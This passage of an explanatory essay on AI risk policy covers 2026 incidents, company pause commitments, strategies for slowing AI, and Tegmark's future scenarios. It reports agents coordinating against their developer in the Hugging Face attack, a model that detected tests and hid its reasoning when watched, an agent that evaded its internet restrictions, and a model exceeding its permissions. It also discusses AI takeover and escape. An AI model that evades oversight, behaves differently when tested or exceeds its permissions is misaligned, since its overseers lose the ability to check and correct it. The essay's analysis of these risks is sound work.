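Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the American government's main AI agency, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but speaks here only for himself. His *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) argues that the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. The main differences were that the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome and did not aim to take full control. Those differences are large, but the attack still met the demand for real rather than hypothetical cases, because hundreds of AI agents had worked together to do something their developer did not want and had harmed an outsider.

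The attack also exposed a gap in if-then commitments. It happened during a test, the step that is supposed to reveal danger safely, so a commitment that applied only to releasing a model would not have prevented it.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI followed the four steps more closely with its next major model, GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability in its safety framework, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 18 August, it announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its own account in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). On 1 September, it confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level. Two days later, it began to release the model but limited access to the full hacking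 abilities to a small group of testers.

*Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) calls the pause expensive and admirable but describes a serious problem with the tests. About half the time, Astra detected that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when researchers told it someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

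OpenAI therefore treated two kinds of doubt differently. It acted as though Astra was capable of dangerous hacking because it could not rule that out, but it went ahead even though the testers could not say whether Astra would behave safely. An if-then commitment has to specify how to treat an inconclusive test, and this will matter more as models get better at recognising tests. Suppose a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises half of them, testers will see half of its real rate of misbehaviour, and they can allow for that. If it recognises 99%, they will see only a hundredth of the real rate, which is much harder to allow for.

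There was another pause in September. On the 20th, an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet use, and OpenAI stopped the training run. The Press Trust of India reported that the company also said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools such as internet access. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to summer incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

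Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions. This is the best example of evidence arriving in time, because OpenAI found the fault before release and acted on it.

The gap in releases was short. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #195* that by November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and partly embedded outside evaluators in the company. Those evaluators may be able to judge whether OpenAI corrected the fault or decided to tolerate it, but the public can't tell from the release alone.

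### Anthropic's withdrawn promise

Anthropic once had the clearest commitment to the fourth step. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, it promised to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. It removed that promise in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

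There is a reasonable argument for this, since a careful company that stops in a close race may let a careless one win. But if the leading company is only a few months ahead, as Bostrom estimates, Anthropic might never have a large enough lead for the promise to apply.

OpenAI has a similar exception. Rodriguez notes that in 2025 the company added a clause to its framework saying it might relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without such requirements. Exceptions like these allow one careless company to release the others from their promises. This is most likely in a close race, when companies have the strongest commercial reasons to cut corners.

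The companies' actions in 2026 did not closely match their written promises. Six months after it removed its pledge, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI paused even though competitors continued. Both pauses were short and came just after embarrassing incidents at the companies, so they don't show what a company would do if safety required it to stop for a year while its rivals caught up.

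Legislation could remove this difficulty by binding every company at once. Mowshowitz writes in *AI #191* that somebody leaked a draft bill in October that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. He considered it weaker than a rival proposal, the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later published a list of five things he thought AI legislation should include.

### Would a superintelligence give a warning?

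All the warnings of 2026 came from systems that people could still stop. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also left tens of thousands of messages that investigators could read. A more capable system might leave no such record, and Astra already revealed less of its reasoning when it could tell that it was being watched. Clear warnings could therefore become rarer as AI becomes more dangerous. However, developers learn from each incident what to watch for and can use AI to help them watch, and nobody knows which effect will be larger.

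*On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an interview in which Christiano says that if companies move quickly, their methods of assessing risk would probably not detect a loss of control until too late. He also fears that if a company built a very powerful system and then delayed using it, someone would steal it. He would therefore slow down now, while companies improve their security and oversight, so that they can stop later, when it matters most. Bostrom's advice to hurry first and pause at the end assumes that companies will be able to stop then.

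Forecasts have become more urgent since October. In November, METR published a report on how much AI is speeding up AI research, and several forecasters brought their dates forward, as Mowshowitz describes in *AI #194*. Christiano now gives a one in three chance that a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government will exist within a year if nothing slows development.

Even waiting to see whether he is right would settle little. Suppose someone is equally confident in Christiano's estimate and in a rival view that this cannot happen within a year. If the year passes quietly, the probability that Christiano's estimate was right falls only from 50% to

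(0.5 × 2/3) / (0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 1) = 40%

Mowshowitz makes the same point without calculations. He expects some people to treat an uneventful 2027 as proof that the warnings were foolish, but says the forecasters should lose only some of their credibility.

Governments may also need a much worse incident before they act. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who advise the American government on AI risk, expect an "AI Chernobyl", an accident with a large death toll. In Shapira's interview *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris imagines a month-long power cut that affects 93 million people and kills two million. He thinks Donald Trump would then negotiate directly with Xi Jinping to stop AI development in both countries. But he says the technology to verify such an agreement does not yet exist, so the United States could not be confident that China had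 stopped.

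## What should be done now, and what can be left until later?

If clear evidence of danger may come too late, people have to decide what to prepare for before they have it. Some people would prepare only for misalignment. They argue that a misaligned superintelligence would take over and make every other preparation pointless, while an aligned one could solve the remaining problems better than people can.

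MacAskill and Moorhouse accept part of this argument. If AI will soon discover drugs much faster than chemists do, a chemist who searches for drugs by hand today mainly helps patients who need one before then. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology or for technologies that change what people want, because these will probably come late in an intelligence explosion.

But other preparations still have value despite the risk of a takeover. Someone who puts that risk at 60% should expect them to matter in the other 40% of cases, while someone who puts it at 1% should expect them to matter in 99%. If the two agree about everything else, the first person should value these preparations about two fifths as much as the second does, which is a reason to do less of them but not to drop them.

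### What can't wait for superintelligence

Some problems will arrive before an aligned superintelligence can help. AI may become good enough at persuasion to disrupt public debate before governments have AI that can help them respond. A small group could also use AI of intermediate ability to seize a country or an AI company. Any superintelligence built later would belong to that group, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come before an AI takeover, because AI can seize power more easily with the help of people who already have power.

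Other problems may come late but can only be solved early. Politicians and chief executives usually hold their jobs for years, and replacing them takes months or longer, so whoever is in charge just before an intelligence explosion will probably be in charge during it. AI researchers can influence companies now because companies need them, but they will lose most of that influence once AI does their work. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that they form a union soon and refuse to work for companies or governments that cross certain lines.

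A superintelligent adviser would also be useless to leaders who couldn't use it or wouldn't listen to it. When the paper appeared in March 2025, British and American civil servants working on sensitive subjects could not easily use the best AI models available to the public. Politicians already choose human advisers partly for their loyalty, and they could choose AI advisers the same way.

Developers have to decide in advance how an AI adviser should behave. Suppose it is told to obey both the American constitution and the president, and the president orders something that may be unconstitutional. Developers must decide how sure the AI has to be that the order is unconstitutional before it refuses. They can't leave this question to a superintelligence, because they would have to build some answer into it first.

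### Agreeing before anyone has won

Some agreements are easiest to reach while nobody knows who will benefit from them. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's example, the United States and China promise that whichever of them builds superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. While the outcome is uncertain, both could prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of having all of them, but once one country has won, it has no selfish reason to share.

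Whether two countries would agree to share the world's resources depends on how likely each thinks it is to win them all. Suppose a country values a share s at √s, so the first few per cent matter most. A guaranteed 20% is then worth about 0.45, while a 20% chance of everything is worth only 0.2. A country that expects to win with probability p will accept any share larger than p². If both countries put their chances at 60%, each wants at least 36%, and a deal is easy. At 75%, each wants at least 56%, which is more than they can divide. Agreement becomes impossible once both put their chances above about 71%, so overconfidence could rule out a deal long before either country wins.

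Making the promise binding is harder, since a country with a superintelligence might be able to ignore anyone who tried to enforce it. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit this is very difficult and hope AI itself could help. An agreement within one country should be easier. Almost all Americans might agree today that no small group should be able to take complete control of their government, and the country already has courts and elections. As it becomes clearer who stands to gain that kind of power, those people will have more reason to resist restrictions and more means to do so.

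### When early work is worth more than late work

Ord begins *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) with a reason to delay, which is that people see distant dangers poorly. A researcher who spends ten years on one approach to AI safety may learn that it was the wrong one, or that other people would have done the work anyway. In either case, she could have achieved more by waiting until she knew more.

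Ord then describes four kinds of work that are worth more if people do them early:

- changing direction, since a group heading the wrong way wastes less effort if it turns sooner
- building lasting skills or influence, which people can then use for longer
- recruiting people or raising money, because both can grow
- work with many stages that must happen in order, as when builders finish one floor of a skyscraper before starting the next

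He thought it quite plausible that, compared with the same work done later, research on a specific risk in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much, and work on growth or direction ten times as much. Those guesses depended on having plenty of time. The survey he relied on gave an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. A movement that grows by 20% a year becomes about 95 times larger in 25 years, but only 2.5 times larger in five. Recruitment is therefore much less valuable if superintelligence is close. Research on specific risks is more valuable than it was in 2014, because the systems to study now exist.

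Nobody knows how close superintelligent AI is. In *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought in March 2026, Ord gives a median date of 2038 for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned, but his 80% range runs from three years to a hundred. He warns that a minister might pick whichever date is most convenient, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and plans as though it won't. He also warns governments against waiting for the uncertainty to go away, because it will probably last until AI is already transforming the world.

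Slow projects can still be worthwhile when dates are uncertain. Ord thinks a new book takes about five years to have much influence, and he gives a one in five chance that transformative AI comes sooner, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. To be the better choice, a slow project with a chance q of finishing too late must be more than 1/(1 − q) times as valuable as a quick one if it finishes in time. That is 1.25 times when q is 20%. Christiano gives a one in three chance of a government-toppling superintelligence within a year. If that chance applied every year, the chance of getting through five years without one would be (2/3)^5, or 13%, and the book would have to be almost eight times as valuable as something that could help at once.

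Plans for a late arrival also have to suit a different world. By 2035 the leading companies and the kind of AI may be different, and American limits on chip sales may have pushed China to build a strong chip industry of its own. Ord would therefore put less effort into plans that depend on today's politicians and companies. He thinks governments and universities do too little to prepare for an early arrival, and people who already specialise in AI risk may do too little work whose benefits would come later.

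A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay, *broad timelines*, agrees that the dates are very uncertain but thinks most people should concentrate on early arrival. In an August interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Ord accepted that preparing for early arrival has advantages, since the work is more concrete and fewer people do it, but he still wants a mixture of work on early and later arrival. The two positions are closer than they seem, because a community can prepare for both cases even if most of its members work on the early one.

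### Sorting the tasks

Alignment research is the clearest example of work that should start now. People can't leave it to an aligned superintelligence, because they need the research to build one. They might leave some of it to weaker AI systems, if they can check the results. Ord's warning about premature research also applies less than it once did. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that slowing AI down to work on alignment made little sense in 2023, when studying the available models was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can study those faults directly.

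Making public institutions faster meets almost every test for acting now. Governments can change their purchasing rules, train staff to use AI, and pay technical experts more. These reforms take years, help with problems that nobody has foreseen, and are easy to undo. MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest agreeing in advance on a sign that an intelligence explosion has begun, such as AI doing half of the work of machine-learning researchers. Otherwise, each advance may look too small to justify a response. Anthropic claims that Claude leads 26% of its research, which would be about halfway to that threshold if the two measures are comparable.

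Some rules on digital minds, meaning AI systems that may be conscious or have interests of their own, are urgent. Nobody knows which systems, if any, are conscious, and later AI might help to answer that. But companies already have reasons to obscure the answer. Many customers want companions that seem to have feelings, whether or not they do. Owners also benefit if their AI says it enjoys serving people or denies that it can suffer. An AI system's statements about itself may therefore become poor evidence of whether it is conscious or has interests.

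MacAskill and Moorhouse would begin with research into which rights make sense for AI, and perhaps a few minimum standards. For instance, a sentient AI might have to be able to refuse a task for good reasons and to say that it wants to stop. A right to leave might require banning its owner from restarting it from a saved copy. Other rights would be dangerous to grant early. If every copy of an AI had a vote, an AI that doubled its numbers daily would outnumber 200 million human voters in four weeks, and people could no longer vote to take the right away. Letting an AI earn and own things would give it less reason to seize power, but more means of doing so.

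Ownership of space may need attention now, even though it seems like a problem for the distant future. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected governments to make major new agreements about space by around 2027, and the last major one has lasted almost sixty years, nearly unchanged. Early claims can last even longer. Russia increased its territory fifty-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly through better weapons, and that land still makes it powerful. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's output, so whoever first built industry in space could come to dominate everyone else without attacking them.

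Governments could agree to postpone decisions about who owns resources in space. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose restrictions on claiming these resources, which might begin only when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. They would also require broad international consent for missions beyond the solar system. People could then decide how to divide the stars later, with better advice. Rules that delay claims are safer than rules that award them, because a mistake written into a treaty can last for sixty years.

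### Four strategies

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, favour resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they recommend measures such as stronger computer security, incident reporting and support for a free press, which would be useful whatever AI turns out to do. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, because a single failure could then affect everyone. Their approach protects well against fraud, hacking and many accidents, but is much weaker against irreversible changes such as extinction or permanent dictatorship.

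A second strategy is to slow the development of the most advanced AI. Employees of AI companies published an open letter on the subject in July 2026, and Amodei's essay followed in September. Amodei would let companies keep training models but limit how quickly they become more capable. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

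Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI has been improving much faster since about the summer because it now helps build its successors. The second is that he fears that within six to twelve months, a group of agents as badly aligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thinks one or two extra years of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger.

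Amodei knows the harm a delay might do, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He also has a commercial interest. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, and that Amodei would restrict sales of advanced chips to China to keep it from overtaking the United States during a slowdown. Rules that slowed every company equally would protect Anthropic's position among the leading AI companies. That is a good reason to let outsiders set the limits, though it doesn't make his argument wrong.

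There are other ways to slow down. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the leading country could build a big enough lead to be cautious without being overtaken, and offer to share the benefits so that others would not try to catch up. Some people want to merge all advanced AI development into a single project. This would end the race between companies but make it easier for a few people to take power.

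The strictest strategy is to ban the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it could be safe and the public supports building it, as the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence proposes. A ban is the natural choice for anyone who doubts that researchers can solve alignment in time. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects even a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely.

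In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz replies that the first of these reasons seems to apply only to a pause that China does not join. He also sees no explanation of why Amodei thinks AI can be built safely, or why Amodei is confident that he would notice if it could not. He asks whether Amodei would want a pause that included everyone. The question is fair because the answer would show whether the disagreement is about China or about the danger itself.

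Supporters of rapid development want the benefits of superintelligent AI sooner. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) notes that people who hope it will free them from ageing need it to come within their lifetimes. Wealth could also make people more careful. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite evidence that richer societies spend more on safety and fight fewer wars, so it would help if AI made the world rich before it became extremely dangerous.

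They also suggest that starting an intelligence explosion earlier could make it less abrupt. If researchers find the easy improvements to AI software now, fewer will be left when AI takes over the research, and a shortage of chips will limit progress sooner. But nobody knows how many easy improvements remain, and hurrying could bring the explosion forward without making it less abrupt, leaving less time for alignment research.

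The table compares what each strategy would cost. "Never" means that superintelligence would not arrive whatever people did.

| Strategy | Cost if superintelligence never comes | Cost if it would come slowly | Cost if it would come soon | Can people reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience | Low, since most of the defences are useful anyway | Low, with time to improve them | Possibly very high, because defences may be unfinished and can't undo a takeover | Mostly |
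| Slowing the frontier | Ordinary AI products improve later | Cures and growth come later, perhaps for little extra safety | A less careful rival may catch up | Yes, but a lost lead may not return |
| A ban | Enforcement, and the loss of useful research close to the forbidden kind | Decades without the benefits | Those who obey fall behind if others cheat | In law, yes, but the powers needed to enforce it might last |
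| Rapid development | Wasted investment, and disruption from weaker AI | Safeguards may fall behind | The least time for alignment research, and possibly extinction | Not once a superintelligence is beyond control |

People can combine some of these strategies. Resilience is compatible with any of the others, and a country could slow its most advanced models while encouraging the use of weaker ones in medicine. But governments can't ban systems and rapidly develop them at the same time, so at some point they have to choose.

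### Choosing without agreed probabilities

People disagree about how likely each case is, so one approach is to look for measures that do tolerably well in all of them. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend this informally. They argue that many preparations would waste little if they proved unnecessary, and compare them to home insurance, which has to be bought before a fire.

The statistician Leonard Savage developed a more exact method. For each case, a strategy's regret is how far it falls short of the best strategy for that case. A cautious person picks the strategy whose largest regret is smallest. With invented values for the four strategies, the results are:

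| Strategy | Never comes | Comes slowly | Comes soon | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience | −2 | 60 | −20 | 50 |
| Slowing the frontier | −5 | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| A ban | −10 | 0 | 10 | 80 |
| Rapid development | 0 | 80 | −100 | 130 |

Resilience has its largest regret if superintelligence comes soon, when it is worth −20 and slowing is worth 30. Slowing's largest regret is smaller than that of any other strategy, so this method favours it without requiring anyone to estimate a probability. A simpler rule is to reject any strategy whose outcome could fall below a set limit. If the limit is −10, slowing and the ban both pass.

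Neither rule helps much if people disagree about the values in the table. Suppose someone thinks that a reckless rival would overtake anyone who slowed down, so that slowing is worth −40 if superintelligence comes soon. The largest regret for slowing then rises to 50, the largest regret for resilience falls to 30, and resilience becomes the better choice. Much of the argument between Amodei and his critics is about the value of slowing down if superintelligence comes soon.

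The regret method can also give a different answer merely because someone proposes a worse plan. Suppose the new plan is a crash programme worth 0 if superintelligence never comes, 120 if it comes slowly and −100 if it comes soon. Its largest regret is 130, so nobody using the method would choose it. But it raises the best result in the slow case to 120. The largest regret then rises to 70 for slowing but only 60 for resilience, so anyone using the method would now choose resilience.

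Ignoring probabilities altogether also gives a far-fetched case as much weight as a likely one. Someone has to decide which cases are credible enough to include, which is a judgement about probability. Like Gardiner's version of the precautionary principle, the search for tolerable results gives no guidance if every strategy could end in extinction.

Measures that are good in every case tend to be modest. Training civil servants to use AI is sensible whatever happens, but it won't stop an AI takeover. Looking for such measures is a good way to choose the first, inexpensive preparations. Whether to take steps that require large sacrifices, such as a ban, depends on how likely people think disaster is, and they can't estimate that using a rule for avoiding regret.

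People may also disagree about values. Bostrom and colleagues try to get around this by asking how the prospect of superintelligence should change each person's priorities, whatever they are now. People who now give very different weights to economic equality could still agree that they should each give it more weight in a world with superintelligence. Similarly, almost everyone would have more reason than usual to prevent a race in which developers neglect safety.

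This works only if most people would want change in the same direction. Bostrom and colleagues also leave out changes that would be self-defeating if everyone made them, such as two rivals each becoming more willing to attack the other. But their list of aims includes both more care over safety and progress fast enough to benefit people alive today. They leave the balance between the two to each person's values, and that balance divides supporters of the four strategies.

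### What governments have done

The first responses to Amodei's proposal were discouraging. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported it, but Trump refused to slow down and said "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and shut the country out of global governance. Alberto concluded that a slowdown would not happen.

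Both governments then took small steps. On 25 September, after Trump met Xi, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two countries, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", The Express Tribune reported. Amodei welcomed the channel, which could stop one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. That would be useful whether superintelligence comes soon or never, but the channel does not oblige either country to share power if that country wins the AI race.

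On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, according to NDTV Profit. The same day, he vowed never to "stifle" AI. Gizmodo reported that on 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force".

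The accord is easy to reverse, because any company can stop complying. That made it easy to sign, but it also makes the accord weakest when a company has the most to gain from breaking it.

In November, Amodei proposed a law that would be harder to abandon. Companies would have to assess their models' risks, test the models, submit to audits and host permanent outside evaluators. The law would also regulate the pace of the most advanced AI, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He wants states to remain free to set stricter rules in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

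Mowshowitz agrees about the states and liability, but doubts that written risk assessments would restrain a company that wanted to evade them. He says Anthropic itself has already written one safety framework to satisfy a California law while keeping another as its real policy. A regulator would need the power to reject inadequate assessments, and someone would have to decide what counts as adequate.

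Outside evaluation has made the most progress in practice. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit outside evaluators, and Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with them. But Mowshowitz wrote on 2 December that the companies were not giving evaluators the full access an employee has, partly to protect trade secrets. Amodei calls these evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down. If they can't see enough to tell whether a company is keeping such a promise, its rivals will have little reason to keep theirs.

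## Which futures did Tegmark describe, and which do people prefer?

Slowing AI down, banning it and building defences are all ways to avoid a bad future. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark asked people which future they would like. He is president and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that organised the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. One chapter describes twelve worlds that might follow during the next 10,000 years if people build superintelligence, or if they don't.

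### An invitation to choose

Tegmark thinks it is a mistake to ask what will happen, as though it were already decided. In an interview for his institute, published as Davey's *Transcript* (2017), he explained that when a student comes to him for career advice, he asks where she wants to be in 20 years. If she said only that she might have cancer or have been run over by a tractor, he would call that a terrible strategy. He thinks humanity plans in much the same way. Films mostly show dystopias, because fear sells, and politicians promise to increase something by 5%. He argues that people who can't say what future they want won't get it. In Science Friday's *What Would An A.I.-Influenced Society Look Like In 10,000 Years?* (2017), he added that people who think only about dangers may become paralysed by fear.

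The comparison with a student is only partly convincing, because a student can pursue the career she chooses, while humanity is billions of people with different wishes and nobody in charge. Knowing what we want is not enough either, since nearly everyone wants peace and there are still wars. But a weaker version of the argument is sound, because whoever builds a superintelligence has to give it some goals, and if nobody else has said what they want, the builders will use their own. Tegmark asks whether the goals should be Donald Trump's, Hillary Clinton's or those of Islamic State, and says the conversation can't be left to "tech nerds like myself".

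### The twelve scenarios

*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) briefly describes each world. The worlds differ in whether superintelligence exists, whether people survive, and who is in control.

In six of Tegmark's futures, people live alongside a superintelligence. In the libertarian utopia, people, cyborgs (part human and part machine), uploads (human minds running on computers) and superintelligences live in peace because they respect one another's property. A benevolent dictator openly runs society by strict rules, and most people approve. A protector god makes people happier but hides so well that many doubt it exists. A gatekeeper does little except stop anyone from building another superintelligence. An enslaved god works for the people who have confined it. A zookeeper keeps a few people alive, and they feel like animals in a zoo.

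In three other futures, people survive without superintelligence. In the egalitarian utopia, they have abolished property and everyone has a guaranteed income. According to Innovation Vista, a consultancy that summarises the book, nobody there builds a superintelligence because nobody has an incentive to. In "1984", a human government watches everyone and bans certain kinds of AI research. In "reversion", people return to a simple life like the Amish.

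People die out in the remaining three scenarios. In "conquerors", AI gets rid of people by a method they don't understand. In "descendants", AI replaces them gently. In "self-destruction", people wipe themselves out, perhaps with nuclear or biological weapons, before anyone builds a superintelligence.

It also matters whether people could later leave a future they regret. The table's last column is a judgement based on Tegmark's descriptions, not something he provides.

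| Scenario | Does superintelligence exist? | Do people survive? | Who is in control? | Could people leave later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | Yes | Yes | No single power | Probably not without the machines' consent |
| Benevolent dictator | Yes | Yes | The AI | Only if the AI allowed it |
| Protector god | Yes | Yes | The AI, secretly | Only if the AI allowed it, and many wouldn't know to ask |
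| Gatekeeper | Only the gatekeeper | Yes | People, except over AI | They could change anything but the ban |
| Enslaved god | Yes | Yes | Its human controllers | The controllers could |
| Zookeeper | Yes | A few | The AI | No |
| Egalitarian utopia | No | Yes | People | Yes |
| "1984" | No | Yes | A human government | Only by changing or overthrowing it |
| Reversion | No | Yes | People | Slowly, by rediscovering technology |
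| Conquerors | Yes | No | The AI | No |
| Descendants | Yes | No | The AI | Perhaps in the early generations |
| Self-destruction | No | No | Nobody | No |

The egalitarian utopia is the easiest to leave, but that also makes it fragile, because one group that secretly built a superintelligence could end it for everyone. The libertarian utopia is fragile because people's safety depends on property law, and the other owners are clever enough to trick them into signing their property away.

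### The benevolent dictator

This scenario tests whether people would give up self-government for a very good life. Because people want different things, the AI divides Earth into sectors. The sive.rs reading notes on *Life 3.0* list sectors for knowledge, art, parties, religion, wildlife and computer games, among others. People can live off the land without worrying about famine. In the virtual sector, the AI feeds and exercises people's bodies while their minds explore simulated worlds.

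Each sector has its own rules, and a few rules apply everywhere. Nobody may harm other people, make weapons, evade surveillance or build a rival superintelligence. The punishment for breaking a rule is either retraining in a prison sector or instant death.

The AI has eliminated disease, poverty and crime, yet Tegmark expects complaints. Some people want more children than the AI allows, some resent the surveillance, and some find their lives hollow. People can move to another sector, but that would solve few of these problems because they have no say in how the AI runs the world.

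The sectors also leave the AI with difficult moral decisions. Suppose a religious sector forbids its members to leave, and a girl born there wants to go. The AI must either overrule the sector or enforce the rule on someone who never agreed to it. The AI would decide by its own values, so it matters whether those values can change. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence's ethics should improve on ours, much as ours have improved on those of slave-owning societies. The computer scientist Ernest Davis considers this too dangerous, and would feel safer with an AI that held the moral views of 2014, or even of 1700, than with one that worked out its own. Fixed values would preserve today's mistakes, but an AI that revised its values might reach conclusions that nobody alive today could accept.

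### The enslaved god

In a 2018 TED talk, transcribed in Amara's *How to get empowered, not overpowered, by AI*, Tegmark says some of his colleagues like the idea of an enslaved god. People would keep a superintelligence disconnected from the internet and use it to create technology and wealth for whoever controlled it. He worries that so much power would corrupt the controllers, or that the AI would outsmart them and escape.

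He also mentions moral qualms about enslaving a superior mind, which depend largely on whether the AI is conscious. In Davey's transcript, he says people would feel no guilt about switching off a robot they knew had no experiences, and imagines owners who would like a button to turn its consciousness on and off. But according to the notes on sive.rs, he points out that people once defended slavery by claiming that slaves were inferior, and that they defend the use of animals and machines by denying that they have souls or consciousness. The controllers of an enslaved god would therefore have a strong motive to decide that it felt nothing.

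In the enslaved god scenario, people control the AI, but most people may not be among the controllers. If an elected government controlled it, voters could insist on using it differently or switching it off. If five executives controlled it, everyone else could be living under a dictatorship. This might therefore be one of the easiest futures for the controllers to leave and one of the hardest for everyone else.

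### Stopping for good

Someone who dislikes both of those futures might want to prevent superintelligence permanently. The gatekeeper does this and otherwise interferes as little as it can. Cyborgs exist, and people have many robot helpers slightly less intelligent than themselves, but Conn describes technological progress as "forever stymied".

This is a lock-in, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define it. Before the gatekeeper starts work, the future may contain many superintelligences or none. Afterwards, the gatekeeper will almost certainly be the only one. People could not easily reverse this, because the gatekeeper would have to protect itself from everyone to do its job. Anyone able to switch it off could then build a rival.

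The gatekeeper's builders could let people end its ban on superintelligence, for example if nine tenths of adults voted to do so in two successive generations. But groups that wanted a superintelligence would then have a reason to manipulate the vote, and the gatekeeper would have to judge whether the vote was fair. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has proposed a temporary alternative, a "Nanny AI" that would slow technological progress while society matured and would have to hand over to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

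A gatekeeper is itself a superintelligence, so people would have to solve at least part of the alignment problem to build one. If they failed, they might get the conquerors instead. The gatekeeper therefore makes most sense to people who think they could safely give a superintelligence one narrow goal but could not teach it human values as a whole.

The government in "1984" would have to watch everyone, though it would not need to align a superintelligence. According to the notes on sive.rs, Tegmark reasons that if only some countries give up a transformative technology, the others will gradually become rich and powerful enough to take over, so the only workable way to give up technology broadly is through a global totalitarian state. This argument seems too strong for a ban on superintelligence alone. As long as building one takes enormous data centres, a treaty with inspectors might be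 enough. If computing became so cheap that a small group could build one at home, enforcing the ban would require much more surveillance.

A human government would probably be less permanent than a gatekeeper, because its officials would die, quarrel and change their minds. The ban might lapse after a few centuries, unless the government used weaker AI systems to keep its officials loyal. In that case "1984" would also be a lock-in, and its rulers could make many other things permanent along with the ban.

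Tegmark also objects that if we gave up advanced technology, an asteroid or supervolcano would eventually kill everyone. In his TED talk, he calls this choice "suicide from a cosmic perspective". But at the natural risk Ord estimates, humanity would last a million years on average, so the danger is a good reason not to give up advanced technology forever, but not a good reason to hurry its development.

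### The descendants

In this scenario, AI systems replace people through a worldwide one-child policy, while treating them so well that they feel like the most fortunate generation ever. If every couple has one child, each generation is half the size of the one before, so it takes about 33 generations to go from eight billion people to one. At 30 years per generation, humanity would last roughly another thousand years. After 300 years there would still be about eight million people, more than enough to repopulate Earth if the AI systems allowed it.

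Tegmark's questions have the same answers in the descendants and conquerors scenarios, where superintelligence exists, people do not, and AI is in control. People who feel differently about the two must care about something else, such as how humanity ends or what replaces it. Tegmark compares the descendants to a child who learns from her parents and achieves what they could only dream of. When a caller to Science Friday made a similar comparison, Tegmark answered that nobody would feel so proud of giving birth to Adolf Hitler.

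In Amara's transcript, Tegmark asks how people could know that the AI systems had adopted their best values and were not unconscious "zombies" imitating them. If nobody were left to experience anything, he thinks the whole cosmos would become a waste of space. Whether the AI systems are conscious also matters under Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe. Conscious descendants with good lives would count as part of humanity, so there might be no catastrophe, but if the descendants were unconscious, almost everything that made the future valuable would be lost.

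Tegmark also asks whether people who don't want humanity to die out should have a say. People who are happy for AI to replace humanity could choose not to have children, but a worldwide policy would make that choice for everyone.

### What Tegmark's readers wanted
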